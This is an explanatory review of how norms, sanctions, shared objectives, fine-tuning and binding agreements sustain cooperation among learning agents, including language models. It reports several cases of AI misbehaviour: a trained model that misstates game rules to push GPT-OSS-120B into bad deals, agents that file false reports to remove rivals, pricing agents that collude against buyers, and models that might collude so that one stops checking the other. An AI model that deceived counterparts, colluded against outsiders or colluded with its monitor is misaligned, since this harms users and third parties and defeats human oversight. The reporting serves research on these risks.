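# Which mechanisms best sustain coordination among strategic learning agents: norms, sanctions, shared objectives and fine-tuning compared

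## The coordination problem and the mechanisms proposed for it

A strategic agent is one whose best choice depends on what other agents choose. Drivers at a junction are strategic agents, and so are AI programs that bargain on behalf of their owners. Such agents coordinate when their choices together produce an outcome that suits all of them. Game theorists, who study these situations mathematically, have known since about 1950 that coordination can fail even when every agent understands its position perfectly and makes no mistakes. Learning adds a further difficulty, because each agent that learns from experience keeps changing the conditions under which the others learn. A mechanism is any change to the agents, their rewards or their surroundings that is meant to sustain coordination. Proposed mechanisms range from unwritten rules of conduct to enforceable contracts.

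### Dilemmas, public goods and stag hunts

The best-known model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes both the same offer. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only convict them of a minor firearms offence. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other robber) and confessing as defecting. In points, where more is better, the game looks like this, with agent 1's payoff first in each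 cell:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives agent 1 one point more either way, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The same holds for agent 2, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Each agent can work out that defecting is better for itself without predicting the other's choice or knowing the other's payoffs.

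Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If one agent switches to cooperating while the other still defects, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to defecting alone raises its payoff from 2 to 3. A social dilemma is any game in which each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

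The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which Bill and Rose each own a cap and prefer the other's. Whatever the other does, each is better off keeping their own cap, so the swap they both want does not happen. Any market has to overcome this problem, and current AI systems do not overcome it unaided. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put six language models into four social dilemmas, one of them with exactly the payoffs above, and told each model to maximise its own points. The newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

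With more than two agents the usual model is the public goods game. Each of *n* agents starts with an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* into a common pool. The pool grows by a multiplier *m*, and every agent receives an equal share of it, whatever that agent put in:

payoff = *e* − *c* + (*m* × total contributions) ÷ *n*

The multiplier lies between 1 and *n*, so each contributed point increases the group's total but returns less than a point to the agent that gave it. Tewolde and colleagues use three agents and a multiplier of 1.5, so a contributed point returns half a point to each of the three. If all contribute an endowment of 1, each finishes with 1.5, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A lone free rider finishes with 2 while the two contributors get 1 each. Retaliation is less targeted here than between two agents, because a contributor that withholds its points to punish the free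 rider hurts the other contributor just as much.

Some coordination failures involve no temptation to defect. In the stag hunt, a game that goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters choose separately between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare, which either can do alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigns a payoff of 3 to hunting hare whatever the other hunter does, 4 to each hunter if both hunt stag, and 0 to hunting stag alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Neither hunter gains by leaving a shared stag hunt, but joining one has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to turn up, because 4 times that probability must exceed the certain 3. Larger groups make the hunt riskier. If ten hunters must all turn up, and each is independently 95 per cent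 likely to, the chance that a given hunter's nine partners all turn up is only 63 per cent.

The stag hunt is a coordination game, meaning that it has several stable outcomes and agents do well only if they settle on the same one. When Tewolde and colleagues ran a stag hunt as a check, the language models GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better outcome.

Skyrms shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability 0.6, giving 2.5 rounds on average, and agents have two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other agent defects and then defect for good, which Skyrms calls Trigger. With the payoffs in the table above, two Trigger players expect 5 points each and two constant defectors expect 2.5. When a constant defector meets a Trigger player, the defector expects 4.5 and the Trigger player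 1.5. Each agent therefore does better by playing Trigger if the other does, but by defecting if the other always defects, so all-round defection remains stable. A mechanism can thus remove the temptation to abandon cooperation without getting agents who already defect to cooperate.

### How agents learn, and why the ground moves

A learning agent changes its behaviour with experience. For AI agents, this change can come from training, the record of the current interaction, or competition between whole agents for users.

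Training changes an agent's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SPIRAL, in which two language-model agents play language games against each other while training updates their weights. When several agents train at once, the reward for a given action changes as the others learn. For example, defection earns 3 while the partner still cooperates, but 1 once the partner has learned to defect. In the simplest approach, naive multi-agent learning, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as a fixed part of the environment. Tewolde and colleagues note that independent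 learners of this kind tend to end up defecting in one-shot social dilemmas.

Most language models keep the same weights once they are in use, but they still adapt because each decision depends on the text they are given. In the repeated games of *CoopEval*, that text includes the outcomes of the previous three rounds. A defection in round four is therefore part of the partner's input in rounds five, six and seven, but not after that. An agent's move can thus change how its partner plays within seconds, without any training.

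Selection can change a population's behaviour without changing any individual agent. Users abandon a model that earns them little for one that earns more, and the mix of agents shifts. The standard model of this is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population average. Suppose a fraction *x* of a population cooperates, and its members are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma above. A cooperator expects 2*x*, and a defector expects 3*x* + (1 − *x*), which is 1 + 2*x*. Defectors earn one point more at every value of *x*, so the cooperators' share falls towards zero. In Skyrms's stag hunt, where *x* is the fraction hunting stag, stag hunters expect 4*x* and hare hunters expect 3, so the stag hunters' share shrinks if it starts below three quarters. Skyrms concludes that under these dynamics a population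 of hare hunters cannot switch to stag. Rare random errors make switches possible in both directions, but the population still spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Stag hunting becomes more likely when agents can learn whom to meet as well as what to do, because stag hunters then find one another.

Selection also changes which strategies do well. Tewolde and colleagues added payment agreements to a public goods game, and the small model Qwen-30B earned the second-highest payoff in an evenly mixed population. Once models with higher payoffs had displaced the weaker ones, it ranked second to last. In practice, all these kinds of learning overlap. A deployed agent adapts within a conversation, its developer retrains it between versions, and its users can stop using it at any time.

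### The families of mechanism

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a study of a simulated marketplace, summarises the classical position that cooperation is fragile unless agents meet repeatedly, can punish one another or can make binding commitments. The AI literature adds ways of changing the agents themselves. Tewolde and colleagues' definition of "mechanism" is narrower than the one above. It covers only additions to a game that leave every original action available and bring in no outside payoff, so it excludes retraining the agents.

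A **norm** is a shared standard that sorts conduct into approved and disapproved. In a queue, for example, everyone can see who has jumped ahead, even though nobody is in charge. Tewolde and colleagues describe a norm called Standing, from the work of the economist Robert Sugden, for AI agents that meet a new partner every round. Every agent starts with the label "good". An agent that defects against good partners becomes "bad" and stays so, and others may then defect against it without losing their own good label. Announcing a norm does not change the payoffs. The announcement may still be enough in a stag hunt, where the hunters only need to know what to expect of each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma defection remains the dominant strategy.

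A **sanction** is a penalty or reward imposed on an agent because of what it did. A passenger caught without a ticket pays a fine, and a marketplace might dock the balance of a selling agent that takes payment and delivers nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of 2 for each defection cuts the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 1, which is less than it would have earned by cooperating. Agents can also sanction one another. An agent playing the Trigger strategy does this by withdrawing future cooperation, and repeated play and public records of past conduct support cooperation through this kind of sanction. When punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, though, agents are tempted to keep cooperating with known defectors and leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding.

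Another approach is to change the agents' goals. A **shared objective** is a reward that counts other agents' payoffs as well as one's own. Members of a fishing crew who each take a share of the whole catch have one, and so do two warehouse robots rewarded in training for the total number of parcels they deliver. Hao and colleagues write the general case as a weighted average of a private payoff and a collective one. In the extreme case, summed reward, each agent's reward is the total of all payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does. However, the owners' separate payoffs have not changed. An agent with summed reward that meets a selfish one will cooperate, leaving its own owner with 0 and the other owner with 3. Gaining in this way at the expense of an agent that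 goes on cooperating is called exploitation.

A **fine-tuning regime** is the data and reward with which a developer further trains a pretrained model before it meets other agents. For example, a developer might penalise a language model in training whenever it defects on a partner who has just cooperated, then release it to interact with strangers. Fine-tuning overlaps with shared objectives, because its reward can be the sum of the agents' rewards. It differs from the other mechanisms by instilling a disposition in advance and leaving the later game unchanged. Tewolde and colleagues doubt that such dispositions will hold up under real-world incentives, since a more selfish model would earn more.

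**Binding agreements** take two main forms, contracts and mediators. A contract is an agreed and enforced set of payments between agents that depends on their actions, like a tenant's deposit. If two agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2, the defector finishes with 1 and the cooperator with 2, which removes the reason to defect. A mediator is a third party that follows a publicly known plan and acts for every agent that delegates to it, much as a navigation app picks the route for every driver who follows it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can cooperate if both agents delegate and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone, so an agent that delegates is never the only cooperator. In *CoopEval*, the language models drafted the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

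### Who has to adopt them

Developers control fine-tuning and shared objectives, and a shared objective also requires a measure of the other agents' rewards. Norms and peer punishment depend on the agents themselves or on whoever writes their instructions. Someone with power over the environment must collect fines and enforce contracts, and agents must still agree to sign a contract or delegate to a mediator.

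Which of these mechanisms are feasible depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single company can choose to train its agents on their summed reward. On a shared platform, no participant can retrain the others' agents, but the operator can fine or suspend them. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can retrain or penalise the agents, which leaves mainly voluntary standards and each agent's own precautions.

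Agents with different owners have begun to deal with one another. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare, but that consumers' agents were beginning to appear as "users" of company services. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where AI agents hire and pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). In an internal trial at the AI company Anthropic, agents acting for 69 employees closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total without any human intervening in the negotiations, according to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026). In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large economy of such agents to emerge unplanned and to run too fast for people to supervise directly.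 The agents themselves provide few safeguards. Across more than 2,500 recorded runs with agents serving different parties, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found no agent that checked another agent's factual claim on its own initiative.

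## Criteria for judging a mechanism

Which mechanism is best depends on who is judging. A company that runs every robot in its warehouse mainly wants the robots to move as many parcels as possible in total. Someone who sends a shopping agent onto a public marketplace also wants to know that strangers cannot cheat it. A competition regulator would look first at the effect on customers, who take no part in the agents' dealings. Eight criteria cover these concerns.

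| Criterion | What counts as doing well | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Joint welfare | The agents together earn close to what full cooperation would give them | Average payoff on a scale from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate) |
| Stability against learners | A self-interested agent that trains against adopters ends up cooperating | A learned best response |
| Resistance to exploitation | Adopters do not lose out to agents that have not adopted the mechanism | A table of every agent paired with every other |
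| Survival under selection | Cooperative agents keep their share when users switch to better earners | Replicator dynamics |
| Cost and information | The mechanism needs little computing, checking or knowledge of other agents | Computing used and data required |
| Resistance to abuse | Agents cannot turn the mechanism against those who comply | True and false positive rates of punishment |
| Transfer | The mechanism still works in new games and with new partners | Tests on games and partners absent from training |
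| Effect on outsiders | People outside the game are no worse off | Prices and other outcomes for third parties |

### Joint welfare

Different games pay out in different units, so their raw payoffs cannot simply be averaged. Tewolde and colleagues put them on a common scale:

welfare score = (payoff − payoff if all defect) ÷ (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent gets 1 point if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, they average 1.5 points, which is a score of 0.5. Individual scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as they do here, where the defector gets 3 points and scores 2, while the cooperator gets 0 points and scores −1.

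The average score also doesn't show how the payoffs were divided. *CoopEval* includes a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest more money in another player's business, which multiplies it by four. The second player decides whether to share the returns. If the first player invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the second player gets 20. The total is 20 in both cases, so both outcomes have an average score of 1.

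### Pairing agents and training against them

Agents that adopt a mechanism may do well with each other but badly with other agents. To test for this, researchers pair every agent with every other agent and with a copy of itself. The table below shows the results for three simple strategies over five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Each cell gives the total score for the agent named at the left.

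| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Always defect** | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Unconditional cooperators earn 10 points each against one another, but against a defector they earn nothing and the defector earns 15. Tit-for-tat also earns 10 with cooperative partners, and it loses only the first round to a defector, finishing with 4 points to the defector's 7.

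Such a table covers only the agents that somebody thought to include. Researchers can look beyond it by training a learned best response, a new agent that tries to earn as much as possible for itself against a frozen copy of the agent under test. A learner that knows there will be five rounds against tit-for-tat can discover that it earns 11 points instead of 10 by cooperating four times and defecting in the last round, which none of the three strategies in the table does. Because a known last round encourages this defection, Tewolde and colleagues keep the end of their repeated games uncertain, with a probability of 0.8 that each round leads to another.

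*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A much smaller model, trained against it in a bargaining game, learned to persuade it to accept bad deals by misstating the rules. A learner's success proves that a weakness exists, but its failure is weaker evidence of safety, because a longer or better training run might have succeeded. The paper therefore offers no worst-case guarantee.

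### Selection: a worked example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a version of the replicator dynamics that proceeds in generations:

new share = old share × own payoff ÷ average payoff

Suppose half of a large population always cooperates, half always defects, and agents meet at random for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator expects 1 point and a defector 2. The population average is 1.5, so the cooperators' share becomes ½ × 1 ÷ 1.5, or one third. Repeating the calculation gives the following.

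| Generation | Cooperators' share | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

One generation later, the cooperators are down to one in 21. The defectors' payoffs fall too, because they have fewer cooperators left to exploit.

Suppose each pair now plays five rounds, and tit-for-tat players replace the unconditional cooperators. A tit-for-tat player expects the average of 10 and 4, which is 7, while a defector expects the average of 7 and 5, which is 6. Tit-for-tat therefore grows from 50 to about 54 per cent of the population in the first generation, and keeps growing. It would have shrunk if it had started below a quarter of the population, because tit-for-tat players would have met each other too rarely.

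Even a population of only tit-for-tat players is not quite secure. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if any small enough group of newcomers playing a different strategy will earn less than the incumbents. Tit-for-tat fails this test because unconditional cooperators earn 10 points among tit-for-tat players, the same as the incumbents, so the cooperators' share can grow by chance. Once it exceeds three eighths of the population, a new defector can expect to earn more than 10 points, and defection can spread.

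Tewolde and colleagues start their six language models at equal shares, run 1,000 steps of a similar rule and report what each model would earn in the final population. However, replicator dynamics can only increase the shares of agents already present, so a population can pass this test and still fall to a strategy that a learner would find, such as defecting in a known last round.

### Ranking agents fairly

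If agents are ranked by the average of their row in the pairing table, the ranking depends on which other agents are in the table. In the five-round table, defectors average 9, tit-for-tat 8 and unconditional cooperators 6.7. Adding two more copies of tit-for-tat puts it ahead of defectors, by 8.8 to 8.2, though no agent has changed its behaviour. This matters for language models, since two versions from one developer may play almost identically.

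*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to rank agents that is unaffected by adding copies of an agent. In a two-user example, each user needs an agent, and a coordinator draws a pair at random, using odds that both users know. Either user may ignore the draw and insist on the same agent every time. The coordinator chooses the odds to make the smallest expected loss from insisting on any agent as large as possible. An agent's deviation rating is the change in a user's expected payoff from insisting on that agent, and it is never above zero. The method fixes the ratings of the agents with the smallest loss, then repeats the step for the rest.

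In the five-round table, the coordinator gives both users defectors three quarters of the time and gives both tit-for-tat players otherwise, so each user expects 6.25 points. A user who always chooses a defector, or always chooses tit-for-tat, expects 5.5, so both agents have a rating of −0.75. Unconditional cooperation brings only 2.5 and has a rating of −3.75. Adding copies of tit-for-tat changes none of these numbers. The ratings compare agents from the point of view of a user choosing one and have little to do with joint welfare. Defectors and tit-for-tat players are rated equally even though two tit-for-tat players earn twice as much together as two defectors.

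### Cost, abuse and transfer

Some mechanisms need information that their users may not have. Piche and colleagues train models by opponent shaping, which takes into account how an agent's actions change what the other agents learn. Their method needs the other agents' rewards during training, but not afterwards. A developer that trains all the agents can supply these rewards, but a competitor is unlikely to share them. Sanctions require ongoing work, because somebody has to check whether an accused agent broke a rule.

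In the competitive settings simulated in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), agents could report rule-breakers and have them removed, and some used false reports to get rid of competitors. Counting removals would make such a system look effective, so Ye and Steinhardt track both the true positive rate, which is the share of rule-breakers removed, and the false positive rate, which is the share of compliant agents removed. If a mechanism removes eight of ten rule-breakers and two of ten compliant agents, the rates are 80 and 20 per cent. Removing agents at random would make the two rates equal on average.

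To get a single score, Ye and Steinhardt plot one rate against the other over successive rounds and divide the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance. The score depends on knowing who really broke the rules. In these simulations another language model judged that, and it agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents. Ye and Steinhardt measure the work of checking reports by the amount of text the checking model has to process.

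Transfer can fail even when every agent has learned a good rule. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. A training method may also fail to transfer to other models. When Piche and colleagues applied the settings that had worked for a Qwen model to Olmo 3, all three training runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text.

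### Where the criteria conflict

A mechanism can produce high welfare among the agents that adopt it and still leave them easy for others to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, a bargaining game designed by Piche and colleagues, two models exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. Models trained on summed reward gave the coins to whichever model valued them more, and each earned 49.9 points per round, almost the maximum. When paired with models trained only on their own reward, they earned 17.5 and the selfish models earned 50.6. Two selfish models earned 27.5 each. The selfish models did better than the cooperative ones against either kind of partner, so selection would favour them.

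Models trained with opponent shaping earned 41.6 with one another, about a sixth less than the summed-reward models, but they earned 26.2 against selfish models, which got 30.0. This protection against selfish models would waste a sixth of the output in a closed warehouse, but it would probably be worth the loss on an open marketplace.

Choosing an enforcement rule involves a similar trade-off between doing very well against one kind of bad agent and doing tolerably against all kinds. Ye and Steinhardt tested a rule called Backfire, which removes any agent whose report the checker rejects. When competing chatbots were explicitly told to abuse the reporting system, Backfire scored 6.83, the best of the five mechanisms tested. In the same setting, it scored 0.72, worse than chance, when the bad agents had picked up their behaviour from fine-tuning on unrelated harmful material. Backfire punishes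 an honest mistake as harshly as a lie, so it also removes compliant agents. A gentler rule, EscRepVote, reduces a reporter's influence by more with each false report. It scored highest in only four of the twelve settings but never scored below 1.77. An operator who does not know what kind of bad agent to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

### When coordination does harm

All the measures above except the effect on outsiders cover only the agents in the game. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are filling stations, and cooperating means keeping the price of petrol high. If both cooperate, they earn 2 each, compared with 1 each if they compete, and their welfare score is a perfect 1. The extra money comes from drivers, who are not in the payoff table. If drivers lose 3 points in total from high prices, the stations' combined gain of 2 still leaves a net loss of 1.

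*CoopEval* itself contains a game of this kind. In its version of the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose a price between $2 and $5, and each is tempted to undercut the other until both charge $2. They get the top score for cooperation when both charge $5. Tewolde and colleagues warn in general terms that agents may cooperate at the expense of others, and they advise caution in using their results.

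Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it, as the two driving models did. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be improved for at least one of them without making any other worse off, as when both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers fix prices. Pricing algorithms may learn that collusion is profitable without any developer intending it, as they appear to have done at German petrol stations.

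The choice of mechanism depends on the type of failure. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that common standards and better error handling can deal with miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion follow from the agents' incentives and will return under the right conditions, regardless of the agents' safety training. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems become more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

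For sellers, price-fixing is an ordinary social dilemma, and the mechanisms that sustain cooperation elsewhere can sustain it too. Two sellers could keep prices high by signing a contract that makes whoever undercuts compensate the other, or by training both their agents on the sellers' summed profits. If the mechanism is stable and survives selection, the harm to buyers lasts longer. Regulators may therefore want to prevent coordination, and Hammond and colleagues cite evidence that forcing sellers to choose from a coarser set of prices can obstruct collusion. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing some models from cooperating, because several AI safety methods use one model to check or attack another and may stop working if the two learn to cooperate.

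## Theory: what each mechanism can sustain and whether learners get there

A mechanism can fail in two ways. Cooperation may not be an equilibrium even with the mechanism in place, so agents who start cooperating soon stop. Or it may be an equilibrium that learning agents never reach. Game theorists can work out exactly when a cooperative equilibrium exists, but they know much less about when learners reach it.

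### How strong each mechanism has to be

Tewolde and colleagues point out that in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. This makes the thresholds easy to derive.

Take repetition first. Suppose both agents play Trigger, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good, and each round leads to another with probability δ. The expected number of rounds is 1 ÷ (1 − δ), and an agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 points in each. An agent that defects now gets 3 points at once and 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

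2 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At a continuation probability of 0.8, a cooperator expects 10 points and a defector 7. At 0.4, a cooperator expects 3.33 points and a defector 3.67.

The same method works for the other dilemmas in *CoopEval*. The three-player public goods game also needs a continuation probability of at least 1/2. The traveller's dilemma needs only 1/4, because undercutting gains a seller $1 once and costs it $3 in every later round. The trust game needs 5/8, because the player who holds the money gains 10 by keeping everything and then loses 6 a round. Tewolde and colleagues use 0.8, which is above all of these thresholds. Their models see only the last three rounds, but that is enough to make defection unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 point, then faces at least three rounds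 of retaliation, in which it loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points.

All this depends on agents not knowing which round is last. If they know, and expect each other to defect in the last round, then cooperating in the round before can't secure any later cooperation. They therefore defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Under a shared objective, an agent's reward is its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 2 + 2*w* by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 3*w* by cooperating and 1 + *w* by defecting. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases when *w* exceeds 1/2, and summed reward, where *w* is 1, is well above that threshold. Larger groups can need a slightly higher *w*. In a public goods game with *n* agents and multiplier *m*, the threshold is (*n* − *m*) ÷ ((*n* −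 1) × *m*), or 0.5 for three agents with a multiplier of 1.5 and 0.56 for seven agents with a multiplier of 1.6.

A contract can make cooperation just as attractive without changing what the agents want. If a lone defector must pay its partner 2, the payoffs become:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

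Each agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation dominant. If both cooperate, no money changes hands, so such a contract costs nothing beyond enforcement.

The mediator described earlier, which cooperates only if both agents delegate, adds delegating as a third option. Agent 1's payoffs are then:

| | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
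|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is safe, in that it never earns less than either alternative. It beats defecting only when the other agent delegates too.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a mediator that learns its plan alongside the agents. Its reward is the total reward of the agents that have delegated to it, and agents decide again every few steps whether to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reward leads to the plan above, because cooperating gives the highest total, 4, when both agents delegate, while defecting earns a lone delegator one point more than cooperating would.

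### Punishment and second-order free-riding

Punishment by other agents is harder to sustain because the punishers have to pay for it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a public goods game from experiments on people. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round, and contributions to the common pool are multiplied by 1.6. Agents can join a group that allows sanctions, whose members receive another 20 tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, and each token spent on reward gives the target 1.

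If all seven agents join, each contributed token returns 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. Withholding a token therefore gains the agent about 0.77, and withholding all 20 gains about 15.4. Five punishment tokens take away 15, which still leaves the free-rider about 0.4 ahead, so it takes six, which take away 18, to make free-riding unprofitable.

There are six other members, so one token from each is enough. This benefits them as a group, because one free rider reduces each other member's earnings by about 4.6 tokens a round, or 27 in total, and they can deter it with 6.

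If there is only one round, no self-interested member will punish. Members decide whether to punish after the contributions are already in the pool, so using a punishment token leaves the punisher one token poorer and gains it nothing. A free rider can work this out, so the threat does not deter it.

If the game continues, punishing may be worthwhile. A token that brings the free rider back to full contributions returns 4.6 tokens to the punisher in every later round. But the punisher would do better if it spent nothing and another member spent two tokens. Every member therefore has an incentive to leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding, and if enough of them do so, the free rider goes unpunished.

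One remedy is to punish members who fail to punish. A single token would be enough, since it takes 3 from an agent that saved 1 by not punishing. But someone has to spend that token too, and the others must know who failed to punish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffle the agents' identifiers every round, so nobody can single out a member who didn't punish in an earlier round.

Rewards cost more than punishment. Each contributor would need a reward of 16 tokens before giving all 20 of its own tokens to the pool became its best choice. The other agents would have to pay that reward every round it cooperated, whereas they would rarely have to carry out a credible threat of punishment. Having a platform operator collect fines automatically avoids second-order free-riding, because no member has to give anything up to punish another.

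### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain cooperation in a wide range of games. In any game with finitely many players and actions, if some combination of actions would make every player better off than a Nash equilibrium does, each mechanism creates an equilibrium with those better payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the continuation probability must be high enough.

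The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that no agent gains by deviating alone from any point in the game onwards, even one that play never reaches. Agents therefore cannot deter defection by threatening punishments they would not want to carry out.

Throughout the proof, the agents agree on the better actions and all return to the original Nash equilibrium if anyone deviates. This threat is credible because returning is each agent's best choice once all the others have returned. The remaining step is to show, for each mechanism, that no agent gains by deviating.

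In a repeated game, an agent that deviates gains once and then loses in every later round. As the probability of another round approaches 1, the expected sum of those losses grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds the gain.

With reputation, the agents use the Standing norm, under which an agent gets a bad reputation only by defecting against a partner with a good one. To apply it, they need to know their partners' records, the records of those partners' partners, and so on back to the start. An agent that sees only its partner's own past moves cannot tell whether the partner cheated or rightly defected against a cheat. Agents that punished would then lose their good reputation, so they would again be tempted to leave punishment to others.

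A mediator can play the better actions if every agent delegates to it, and the old equilibrium actions for those who delegate if only some do. An agent that stays out therefore cannot get more than its old payoff. Under the contract in the proof, each agent that plays its part collects a payment, larger than anything an agent could gain by deviating, from each of the others. If all of them comply, the payments cancel out.

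The proof builds on the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. Roughly, if agents are likely enough to meet again, an equilibrium can give them any feasible average payoffs, as long as each gets more than the others could hold it down to. Repetition can therefore stabilise unfair arrangements as well as fair ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can always secure 1 point a round by defecting, so mutual cooperation qualifies, with 2 points each. An arrangement in which agent 2 always cooperates and agent 1 defects every third round also qualifies. Agent 1 then averages 2.33 points and agent 2 averages 1.33, which is still better for agent 2 than mutual defection.

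Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If everyone else always defects, an agent in a repeated game can do no better than defect. Delegating gains nothing if nobody else delegates, and if a contract needs every agent's signature, signing has no effect when another agent refuses. Universal defection stops being an equilibrium under an automatic fine above 1 or a weight above 1/2 on the partner's payoff, because cooperation is then the best choice whatever anyone else does.

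Some familiar aids to coordination do not create a cooperative equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues list non-binding talk before the game, a public commitment by one player to a fixed move, and a third party that recommends actions but cannot carry them out. With each of these, defecting still yields 1 point more than cooperating.

### Who writes the contract

Contracts can do better than the general theorem suggests if the rules for agreeing on them are right. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen et al., 2024) studies agents that can agree to binding transfers of reward before they act. Its results cover multi-step games, such as driving in traffic or sharing a fishery. If every agent can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible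 total payoff. When agents see only part of the state, a wider choice of contracts still raises welfare.

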